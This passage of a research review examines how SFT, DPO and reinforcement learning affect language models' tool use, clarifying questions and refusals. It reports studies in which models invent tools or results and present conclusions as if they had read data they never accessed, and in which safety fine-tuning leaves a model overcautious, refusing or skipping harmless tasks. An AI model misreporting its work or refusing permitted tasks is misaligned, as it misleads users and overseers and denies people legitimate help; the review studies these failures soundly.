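It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the reasoning itself. A matched random selection scored only 1.4 points lower, and the full set's score varied by about a point between runs, so the filter may have helped partly by favouring certain sources and lengths. Cutting the reasoning is a more direct test, because the questions, calls and answers stayed the same and accuracy still fell by two points. However, the team repeated the shortened examples twice as often to make up for the missing text, so the model also saw the unchanged parts twice as often.

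This study also looked at what the model did with its tools, which most studies of final scores do not. With tools disabled, the model trained on all 2,000 examples and the one trained on the best 320 were about equally accurate (68.9% and 68.6%). With tools available, the first model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points and the second's rose by 1.2. The filtered examples therefore improved how the model behaved when it had tools, but changed its ability to answer directly very little.

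The team also had GPT-6.1-Sol judge samples of the two models' calls after GRPO, on two sets of mathematics questions with images.

| What the judge assessed | MathVista, all 2,000 | MathVista, best 320 | WeMath, all 2,000 | WeMath, best 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first call was justified | 62.5% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| The tool and arguments were appropriate | 21.5% | 35.5% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
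| The model used the code's result correctly | 41.9% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 84.2% |

The largest and most consistent gain was in using results, which is a central part of planning. The model did not consistently improve at deciding whether to start using tools. The first row is especially uncertain because its percentages are consistent with samples of only about 32 trajectories, and the two models' samples could contain different questions.

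With longer training, the two models' tool use diverged further. After 64 updates, the model trained on all the examples used tools on 0.12% of questions. Tool use by the model trained on the best 320 examples had also fallen, to 5.2% after 32 updates, but then rose to 19.1%. This rise would follow from the rule if the model's attempts with tools had become more successful than its attempts without them.

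### Trying the call again from the same reasoning

Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, studied a similar problem in models that already reason at length. They first trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using SFT on 64,000 correct trajectories from a 32-billion-parameter model. Only about a quarter of these trajectories contained a tool call. They thought SFT teaches the mechanics of tool use but leaves the model close to its teacher's level, so they followed it with reinforcement learning.

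During ordinary GRPO, the models used tools in only about 30% of attempts. On about 40% of the questions where they tried a tool, every attempt with a tool failed, compared with about 25% for attempts without tools.

GRPO then either discourages tool use or provides no training signal about it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Two use a tool and fail, and four of the six attempts without a tool succeed. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each tool-using attempt gets an advantage of −1. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. In both cases, the reasoning that led to the tool may have been sound and only the call wrong.

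Kang and colleagues' method, AXPO, returns to that point. When all the tool-using attempts at a question have failed, it keeps the reasoning up to the call and has the model regenerate the call and everything after it several times. It starts with the calls in which the model had the least confidence. If any new version succeeds, AXPO credits the original reasoning with a success, and it compares the new calls only with one another. For the travel assistant, this would mean keeping the decision to search for free dates while trying different searches.

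The method works only if the same reasoning can lead to different calls. When the team resampled 16 calls from one piece of reasoning, a judge model sorted them into about three distinct kinds on average. In about 30% of cases, all 16 were of the same kind, so resampling would probably not help.

On nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 1.8 points more often with SFT and AXPO than with SFT and GRPO. AXPO also raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts, by 2.8, 2.3 and 1.8 points for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Computing power alone doesn't explain the gain, because AXPO with 25% more sampling did 1.1 points better than GRPO with twice as many attempts. These final-answer scores are consistent with the models having learned to make better calls, but testing that directly would require judging the calls, as Hu and colleagues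 did.

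## Which training improves understanding of what the user wants?

Models seem to learn to get the details of a request right mostly from SFT on examples built around users' requests, and only a little from preference tuning. Preference tuning helps more with deciding whether to act, ask or decline. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which preference tuning taught a model to ask more questions without making it worse at calling tools.

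Getting the details of a request right and knowing when to ask for clarification are separate problems. An assistant that books 20 January for a customer who asked for the 19th has made a valid tool call with the wrong date. If a customer has two bookings and the assistant moves one without asking which, it has acted too soon, even if it picks the right one. Most studies train a model to avoid only one of these mistakes.

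### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

*Emerging from Ground* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent deviation" for tool calls that work but depart from what the user asked for. These mistakes are hard to detect because the software reports no error.

Their method, RISE, builds training data backwards, from calls to requests:

1. GPT-4o writes calls to 728 tools on 100 public MCP servers. The team runs the calls and keeps those that work.
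2. GPT-4o combines the working calls into longer trajectories. Some calls run in sequence, some run in parallel, and some depend on an earlier result.
3. A language model writes a user request that would lead to each trajectory. It replaces technical details that a user wouldn't know, such as "ID 123", with phrases such as "that order".
4. The model finds the argument values that come from the user's request and replaces them with wrong ones.

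In one example, a user asks for a micro brewery in Denver and three more of the same type. RISE can change the type, city, state and number because they all come from the request, but it doesn't change an internal ID that one tool passes to another. The wrong value it substitutes may be the opposite of the right one ("most expensive" for "cheapest"), something similar ("train" for "flight") or something unrelated ("banana" for "smartphone"). The wrong value must have the same data type as the original so that the call still looks valid.

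Xiong and colleagues used the original trajectories for SFT and paired them with the altered ones for DPO. They tested five models on a random fifth of the synthetic data. The table shows intent accuracy, the share of cases where the model's actions matched what the user wanted.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 47.2% | 8.3% | 50.2% |
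| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7% | 67.9% | 39.7% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.9% | 60.3% | 7.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.3% | 44.1% | 24.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 26.7% | 11.8% | 27.5% |
| Average | 15.2% | 49.3% | 18.3% | 50.4% |

On average, SFT alone added 34.1 points, DPO alone 3.2 and both together 35.3, so DPO added only 1.2 points after SFT. The DPO pairs target the values that come from the request, but accuracy on those values rose only from 53.8% after SFT to 55.8% after both stages.

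The paper reports its averages inconsistently. Its abstract gives improvements of 35.28% in task completion and 23.27% in intent accuracy. Its results section instead gives 35.28% for intent accuracy and 23.27% for accuracy on the values from the request. The full table supports the results section, and task completion rose by 27.3 points.

The untrained results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are also identical in four of six columns, including intent accuracy. That is very unlikely for two different models, so at least one row probably contains a copying error. If the error is in Qwen3's row, the average gain from DPO alone is unreliable, because the other four models gained nothing on average. The 1.2-point gain from adding DPO after SFT doesn't depend on the untrained scores.

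DPO may have had little effect because a language model invented the wrong values. After SFT, a model probably gives "banana" almost no probability when the user asked for a smartphone, so lowering it further changes nothing the user would notice. RISE also discards altered calls whose values changed too little by its measure. This probably removes many near misses, such as the 20th for the 19th, which a trained model is more likely to produce. TTPA, described earlier, built its pairs from tokens where the model was nearly undecided, but Xiong and colleagues did not try such pairs.

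A model can complete a task without doing what the user wanted. After both training stages, the models completed 89.7% of tasks on average, but their intent accuracy was only 50.4%. GPT-5 nano, which the team tested without training it, completed 69.0% of tasks, with an intent accuracy of 29.6%.

Training on RISE's data also helped on tests from other sources. Intent accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on ToolBench, 10.1 on ACEBench and 1.6 on DICE-Bench, which uses conversations among several people. These comparisons include only untrained models and models trained with both stages, so they can't show whether DPO contributed. The measure is also a little puzzling, because it isn't simply a stricter version of task completion. On ACEBench, untrained Qwen2.5 had an intent accuracy of 61.3% but completed only 27.8% of tasks.

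### Pairs that teach a model when to ask

All of RISE's requests come from calls that worked, so the model doesn't have to learn when to hold back. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, built preference pairs for that decision. They describe a conversation with a tool-using model as a path through five states:

1. The conversation has just begun.
2. The right tool is clear, but some required values are missing.
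3. The right tool is clear and all the values are known.
4. The model has made the call and is waiting for the result.
5. The result has arrived, and the model can write its answer.

If a request is complete, the conversation goes straight from state 1 to state 3. If a value is missing, the conversation first passes through state 2, where the model asks for it. If no tool fits, the model declines and the conversation stays in state 1. Each preference pair contains a right path and a wrong one for the same request.

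| Customer's request | Preferred conversation | Rejected conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Move booking 4471 to 19 January | The model makes the call | The model asks for details it already has, or declines |
| Move booking 4471, with no date | The model asks for the date, then makes the call | The model invents a date, or declines |
| Choose a seat, with no tool for seats | The model declines | The model calls a tool anyway |

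Jung and colleagues built 16,794 pairs without anyone having to judge the replies. They started from Glaive's conversations and had GPT-4 Turbo remove values from complete requests, so they knew which requests were incomplete. To create requests that the model should decline, they removed the right tool from the list.

The preferred and rejected conversations usually differ in length, which causes a problem for DPO. Jung and colleagues adapted the loss from DMPO, the method for whole trajectories described earlier. They give turn t of a conversation with T turns the weight (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ), counting turns from 0. With γ = 0.5, the weights add up to 2.43 for a three-turn conversation and 1.67 for a two-turn one. When the model should ask a question, the preferred conversation is longer, so it gets more total weight and the pair looks easier than it is. They therefore divide each weight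 by the total for its conversation. They also subtract a fixed margin from the difference between the two conversations, so the model has to separate them more clearly before the loss becomes small.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on a Korean test. The second row is an important control in which the model gets the preferred conversations without the rejected ones.

| Training | Correct calls | Asking for missing values | Declining |
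|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred conversations | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| SFT, then DPO without the new weights or margin | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| SFT, then the full method | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 91.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

More SFT improved asking and declining but nearly halved the share of correct calls. DPO improved both without that loss. Jung and colleagues think the rejected conversations taught the model when a question is unnecessary, which SFT can't teach directly. This is plausible, but in many of the preferred conversations the model makes the call immediately, so such a large drop after SFT is surprising. Poor training settings may explain part of the drop, and each result comes from a single run.

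The scores are consistent with a test that has 36 items for asking and 23 for declining. If so, the full method got only four more of the asking items right than the extra SFT did, and the two tied on declining. The gap in correct calls is much more convincing, at about 28 of 70 items.

The method also improved asking in two of the team's own models, from 69.4% to 83.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.0% to 83.3% in the 3.1-billion-parameter one. But declining fell from 91.3% to 82.6% in the larger model and didn't change in the smaller one. Only 1,129 of the pairs show a model correctly declining, which may be too few.

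### Calling, asking and declining on a larger test

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested the same decision on 3,652 questions. Each question has four possible responses: a tool call, a request for missing information, an admission that the model can't help, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs a tool. The model's choice is the response it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length in the main scores.

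Ross and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, an 8-billion-parameter model. The first had SFT on existing tool datasets. The second had SFT on those datasets plus examples made for When2Call. The third had the same SFT as the first, followed by preference tuning on When2Call pairs with reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO. The percentages below come from the counts they published for each kind of question.

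| Right response | Existing SFT | SFT with When2Call | Existing SFT, then RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Ask for missing information | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Decline | 17% | 40% | 66% |

After training only on existing tool data, the model chose to call a tool for 69% of the questions with missing information. Both new kinds of training, SFT and preference tuning, corrected much of this. SFT did better at asking and calling, and preference tuning scored higher overall on this test only because it did much better at declining.

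Preference tuning has a larger lead when the models write their own responses. GPT-4 Turbo sorted 300 of these responses into the four types, and the team calculated an F1 score that weights each type equally. The 8B model scored 34.8 after existing SFT, 57.1 after SFT with When2Call and 66.1 after preference tuning. Ross and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice test underestimates the newly trained models because they have learned their own ways of wording a question or refusal.

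Preference tuning also did less harm to ordinary calls. The 8B model scored 62.2% on BFCL's live requests after existing SFT, 57.5% after SFT with When2Call and 62.5% after preference tuning. BFCL also checks the arguments, which may be why the score didn't fall after preference tuning despite the 77% in the table. Half of the preference data compared a correct call with one that had missing or wrong arguments, or that left out some of the required calls, so the model may have made fewer but better calls. With the 4B model, preference tuning lowered the BFCL score from 57.9% to 54.0%, and SFT with When2Call lowered it to 51.7%.

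The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two sets of data differ. The SFT set had 2,000 new examples for each right response. The preference set had a larger share of tool calls, and only it included the faulty calls. Unlike Jung and colleagues, the team also didn't try SFT on the preferred responses alone. The comparison in the smaller study is therefore better controlled.

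Larger models aren't reliably better at this decision. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool for 95% of the questions with missing information. Qwen 2.5 72B asked for the information 64% of the time but correctly declined only 4% of the time. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* and reported overall accuracies of 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 42.3% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

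Zhou and colleagues also trained the 4B model with reinforcement learning on When2Call's training questions. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward for the right decision, raised its accuracy only from 69.4% to 72.5%. The model called far fewer tools that didn't exist, but it made up direct answers more often (24.8%, up from 17.1%). The share of its wrong decisions that it made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. Such overconfidence also slows learning, because the model rarely tries the right decision.

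To correct this, they multiply the reward for the decision by σ(m / 0.1), where m is the perplexity of the wrong responses minus that of the right one. Perplexity is 1 for a response to which the model assigns a probability of 1, and it rises as the response becomes less likely. If the wrong responses have a perplexity of 1.3 and the right one 1.2, the factor is 0.73; if the figures are swapped, it is 0.27. With this change, accuracy reached 80.8%. The model also kept most of its ability to handle longer conversations. Its BFCL multi-turn score fell from 52.0% to 22.8% with ordinary GRPO, but only to 49.6% with the new reward.

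### Does ordinary preference data discourage questions?

When2Call and DiaTool-DPO use preferences to teach models to ask questions, but several researchers argue that ordinary preference data teaches models not to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the cause is how annotators compare responses. An annotator sees the conversation so far and two possible replies, but not what happens next. "I've moved your booking to the 19th" looks like a finished job, whereas "Which of your two bookings do you mean?" looks like a delay. The question is better only if its answer leads to a better result, which the annotator doesn't see.

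In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had language models write the next message at each point in human conversations from emotional support, teaching and persuasion. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and short acknowledgements such as "I see". The models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these.

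One study trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimization (DPO), saving ten checkpoints at each stage. SFT had no clear effect on how closely the model matched people in where it asked questions and gave acknowledgements. During DPO, the match grew steadily worse for both questions and acknowledgements. Llama models that others had trained on human feedback showed a similar decline after preference tuning.

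UltraFeedback, the preference data that Shaikh and colleagues used for Mistral, may explain why. Questions appeared in 13.8% of its preferred responses and 18.4% of its rejected ones. But this count includes every kind of question, so some may be offers of further help that add nothing. UltraFeedback's preferences are also synthetic, so they aren't direct evidence of what human annotators prefer.

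The evidence is weaker for clarifying questions than for the whole group. In the emotional support conversations, clarifying questions made up 0.5% of Mistral's messages after SFT and 0.9% after DPO, compared with 3.1% of the human messages. The model already asked very few before preference tuning, and DPO didn't make them rarer. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, but that change is within the margins of error. None of the conversations involved tools.

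Prompting wasn't a good remedy. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-ups rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but their placement agreed with where people asked them slightly less than chance would predict.

### The same pairs with different labels

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test of the labelling problem. They used short factual questions, many of which have different answers depending on what the user means. They trained models to ask clarifying questions, sampled several possible questions for each request, and formed preference pairs from them. They then labelled the same pairs in two ways:

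- An existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies, scored the questions.
- A simulated user answered each question, and the model then gave its final answer. The better question was the one that led to the right answer for more users.

The table shows F1 scores for the final answers, which measure how well they match what different users wanted.

| Base model | SFT only | DPO with the reward model's labels | DPO with outcome labels |
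|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The algorithm and the pairs are the same in the last two columns, so the gain of 4 to 6 points comes from the labels. This is the best evidence that ordinary preference data causes the problem, rather than preference tuning itself.

The results also explain why Shaikh and colleagues' findings don't conflict with DiaTool-DPO or When2Call. Shaikh and colleagues trained on general comparisons, in which questions were more common among the rejected responses. The two tool studies used comparisons in which asking was the preferred response whenever a value was missing. Their builders had removed the value, so they didn't need to simulate the rest of the conversation to know that asking was right. Davinci-Tool's pairs, which a program labelled by task outcome, also helped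 most on requests with a missing value. Outcome labels are more useful for ordinary requests, where nobody knows in advance whether a question will help.

Zhang and colleagues' models always ask a question in this experiment, so it tests which question they ask but not whether they should ask one. In another experiment, the models could also answer directly, and ties went to the direct answer to discourage unnecessary questions. With Llama 2, DPO raised F1 from 21.3 to 24.3, but the model's choice of when to ask matched human judgments of ambiguity in only 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices).

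The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. GPT-4 played the user and knew the right answer. The team removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have included hints. In the first experiment, always asking a clarifying question improved answers even when the user's question was unambiguous and there should have been nothing to clarify. With Llama 2, F1 on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 when the model answered directly to 38.3 when it always asked first.

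### Rewarding what happens after a question

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average over these continuations of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity score

The task score measures the final document, code or answer. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A judge model supplies the interactivity score. An immediate reward for task success would be zero when the model asks a question, because it hasn't produced an answer yet. Looking ahead allows training to reward the question for the answer it makes possible.

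Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward with SFT, DPO and PPO. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11.0% before training to 13.5% after SFT and 16.5% after DPO with new conversations generated during training. Without this training, the model reached 12.5% when prompted to ask questions.

Unlike most work on this subject, the study also tested the model with real people. Each of the 201 participants wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those who used the untrained model and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people whose assistant was prompted rather than trained to ask questions, so better questions can save time overall. Some participants still complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Writing a document is different from using tools, where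 a wrong guess may change a customer's booking before anyone can correct it.

The team then tested a version trained on coding conversations on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

CollabLLM asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions as its base model. But the gap between the two columns grew from 7 points to 25, so the model was also better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong guess. A travel company might accept the extra questions before issuing a refund but not before running a search.

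*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a question by comparing two sets of attempts that start from the same point in a conversation. In one set the model asks the question, and in the other it continues as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in average success between the two sets. The comparison is needed because a model that succeeds after asking a question might have succeeded without it. If two suitable flights have the same airline but different arrival times, asking which airline the customer prefers has no value, but asking about an arrival deadline may have a lot.

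The value of asking a question changes during training, since a model that gets better at using answers gains more from asking. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring this value while training two models together, one that carries out tasks and a small controller that predicts whether a question is worth asking. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy at recognising incomplete requests on a test called IN3 (first column) and its success rates on τ²-Bench (other columns).

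| Training | Incomplete requests | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| SFT | 77.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% | 21.8% |
| GRPO on task success | 66.1% | 24.3% | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Reward for information gained | 66.7% | 25.0% | 18.0% | 22.1% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 24.9% |

Rewarding task success barely improved the model's ability to recognise incomplete requests, whereas SFT improved it by almost 12 points. CLEAT did better than both, though its lead over GRPO in telecom is too small to mean much. It also did better than CollabLLM on IN3 and on a separate clarification test. Part of its advantage comes from the controller, which still helps choose questions after training. Without the controller, scores across the tests fell by 0.4 to 6.1 points.

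*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) introduces the reward for information gained, which values a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. In CLEAT's comparison, the model trained with this reward scored lower on retail than the untrained model. This may be because an informative question can still be irrelevant to the decision, and asking it uses a turn that the model may need for the task.

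Asking more questions doesn't reliably help in software work either. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions, partly because the extra answers added irrelevant information. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Both that study and CLEAT used simulated users, so neither shows how many questions a real customer would tolerate.

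## What does each kind of training damage?

Most of the damage comes from training that rewards one kind of response and includes too few cases where that response is wrong. Reinforcement learning on tool tasks can make a model call tools it doesn't need, or tools that don't exist. SFT on ordinary tool tasks can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and SFT on refusals can make it much worse at ordinary tasks. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, but researchers have mostly tested the remedies on a few open models.

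### Calling tools for questions the model can already answer

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level mathematics word problems. Each model tried every problem eight times without tools, then again with the option of running Python code. On problems they usually solved without tools, the models still made about 0.9 tool calls per problem.

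Having the tool also seemed to make answers worse. On these easy problems, accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points, depending on the type of model. Part of that drop is probably a selection effect, because the team chose the easy problems by the models' scores without tools, and some of those scores were lucky. Pooling the easy and hard problems removes the effect, but most of the drop remains in several models. Over the whole test, accuracy falls from 95.3% to 91.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 94.9% to 88.8% for ReTool-32B, which had reinforcement learning with a Python tool. But SimpleTIR-7B, whose training filtered out attempts with wasted turns, gains about 10 points.

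Zeng and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that models misjudge what they know. The team estimated each model's unaided ability from 1,024 attempts per question and found no consistent link between that ability and the number of calls. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question even where it was right more than 90% of the time without help. (Another table in the paper gives the same model 0.56 calls per easy problem, so the two experiments probably used different settings.)

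They address this with DPO. For each problem, the preferred response reaches the right answer with about one tool call at most, and the rejected one makes many. On their combined test, DPO cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% and Qwen3-8B's by 22.7%. The table shows the separate results, including those for two sets of competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

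| Model | Test | Accuracy before DPO | After | Calls before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool-32B | GSM8K | 87.3% | 94.2% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 43.3% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 86.1% | 89.6% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

After DPO, ReTool-32B scored 94.2% on GSM8K, about the same as it scored without a tool, so DPO mostly undid the harm on easy problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and Qwen3-8B's gains and losses there amount to two or three problems.

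The second cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer. Suppose a tool raises the chance of a right answer from q to p. Using it is worthwhile if

(p − q) R > λc

where R is the reward for a right answer, c is the extra cost of using the tool and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If a right answer earns 1 and a call costs 0.05, the call has to raise the chance of success by more than 5 points. Most training ignores cost, so λ is 0 and even a tiny gain justifies a call. During reinforcement learning of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per competition problem.

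This is the opposite of the collapse in tool use described earlier, but the same rule can explain both. Tool use grows if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. Code probably helps on hard training problems, and the model then uses it on easy ones too.

Zeng and colleagues continued the training but subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a right answer for each tool call the model made. The 7B model's average number of calls across the three tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7. The 32B model's calls fell by a similar proportion, and accuracy changed by only about a point for both models.

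A fixed deduction could also discourage useful calls on hard questions. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, therefore make the penalty depend on difficulty. Their method, EAPO, bans tools in at least two of every 16 attempts, to test whether the model can manage without them. It then multiplies the reward by

d + (1 − d) e^(−β(n − m))

where d is the share of attempts that failed, n is the number of calls in this attempt, m is the fewest calls in any successful one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an attempt makes enough extra calls to bring the exponential term down to 0.5. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, it keeps 56% of its reward. If only two succeeded, it keeps 94%.

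With Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO gave better answers than GRPO on four sets of search questions and made fewer calls, 2.08 per question compared with 2.87. On mathematics, it was more accurate than GRPO but made no fewer calls. It still ran code about once per GSM8K problem, although the untrained model solves 90.2% of these problems without tools. Zeng and colleagues' simpler penalty cut calls on GSM8K to 0.3 per problem for a model with the same base, with about the same accuracy. Both studies cover only Python and search, where a needless call wastes time and money, whereas a needless call in a booking system could change a booking.

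### Inventing tools and results

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to invent tools. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then took that tool away. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should admit that it can't help.

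Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool tasks, once with written reasoning before each call and once without. They then tried two remedies on the model that reasoned.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wrong response, no tools | Wrong response, irrelevant tool | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
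| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step rather than to reinforcement learning in general. The comparison can't fully establish this, because the model that reasoned also learned much more about using tools, as its reward shows, and that learning alone might have made it overeager. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models also instructed them to think and then call functions, which may have helped push the rate to 100%.

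Two other experiments do point to reasoning. GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised both rates. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which changes no weights, raised its rate with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. But with no tools, its rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, so the problem is much smaller in some models.

This damage would not show up on ordinary tests. The model trained with reasoning scored only 2.6 points lower on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and its score on a set of BFCL's multi-turn conversations rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

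To look for a mechanism, Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after the mathematics training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. The training changed how the model represents tool requests, even though the training data contained none. That doesn't prove the change caused the inventions, and they acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

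The DPO pairs covered both possible mistakes, inventing a result when the tool was missing and refusing when it was available. The preferred response admitted the tool was missing in the first case and called it in the second. Training on these pairs made the model more honest but cut its reward on ordinary tasks by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which argues for training models to abstain when they should, also presents it as unresolved.

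One DPO experiment is weak evidence that a trade-off is unavoidable. In a small test, DiaTool-DPO, described earlier, made a model better at declining without reducing its share of correct calls. Researchers also disagree about how training affects hallucination in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews one study in which SFT followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it even after SFT.

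Invented tool names are easier to deal with. Liu lists every valid tool in the prompt at each step, and a program checks each name before running the call and returns an error with the valid names if it is wrong. With these measures and examples of recovery in the SFT data, invented calls fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after GRPO. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make the problem worse, at least when the surrounding software corrects mistakes during training. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check on both the tool's name and its arguments that needs no retraining.

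Such checks can't catch a model that makes a valid call and then misreports it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task that lacked the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools, then presented their conclusions as if they had read the application. The travel assistant could likewise check the company's general policy and then tell a customer that their own ticket is refundable.

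### When safety examples suppress tool use

Training a model to refuse harmful tasks can leave it unable to do ordinary ones. The clearest case involves the *AgentAlign* dataset, whose 18,749 examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with full solutions. Its builders wrote both kinds of request from the same sequences of actions so that the model would learn to judge a task's purpose and not just the tools involved. They also added about 4,000 ordinary examples from ToolACE and Glaive.

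In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-4B on this dataset. The share of safe responses on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, rose from 60.8% to 100%. But the model lost most of its ability to handle BFCL's multi-turn conversations, whereas the dataset's builders had found little loss on harmless tasks.

| Fine-tuned by | Model | Test of ordinary tasks | Before | After |
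|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAlign* | Ministral 8B | AgentHarm's harmless tasks | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | AgentHarm's harmless tasks | 53.4% | 64.2% |
| | Functionary Small | AgentHarm's harmless tasks | 45.9% | 53.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BFCL multi-turn | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| | Qwen3-4B | API-Bank | 85.6% | 64.8% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of test. AgentHarm's 176 harmless tasks are counterparts of its harmful ones, and the training data also includes harmless requests built to match harmful ones. The AgentHarm tasks give partial credit, whereas on BFCL one missing call can fail the whole conversation.

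They also think the model had become overcautious and largely stopped calling tools. This is plausible, but they didn't train a second model on the same data without the refusals, so some of the loss may have come from the fine-tuning itself. In Laskar and colleagues' study, fine-tuning all the weights of a Qwen3-4B model on ordinary tool data lowered its score on two of three tests. *AgentAlign*'s requests also don't include users who add new requirements partway through, which its builders list as a limitation. The model may therefore have learned to stop after one request, as the model trained on single-turn Toucan tasks apparently did.

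The damage depends heavily on the mix of training examples. When *AgentAlign* removed the harmless examples from its training data, Qwen2.5 7B's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%, and the model refused more of them. Adding harder conversations with several user turns might therefore prevent much of the loss, though neither team tested this.

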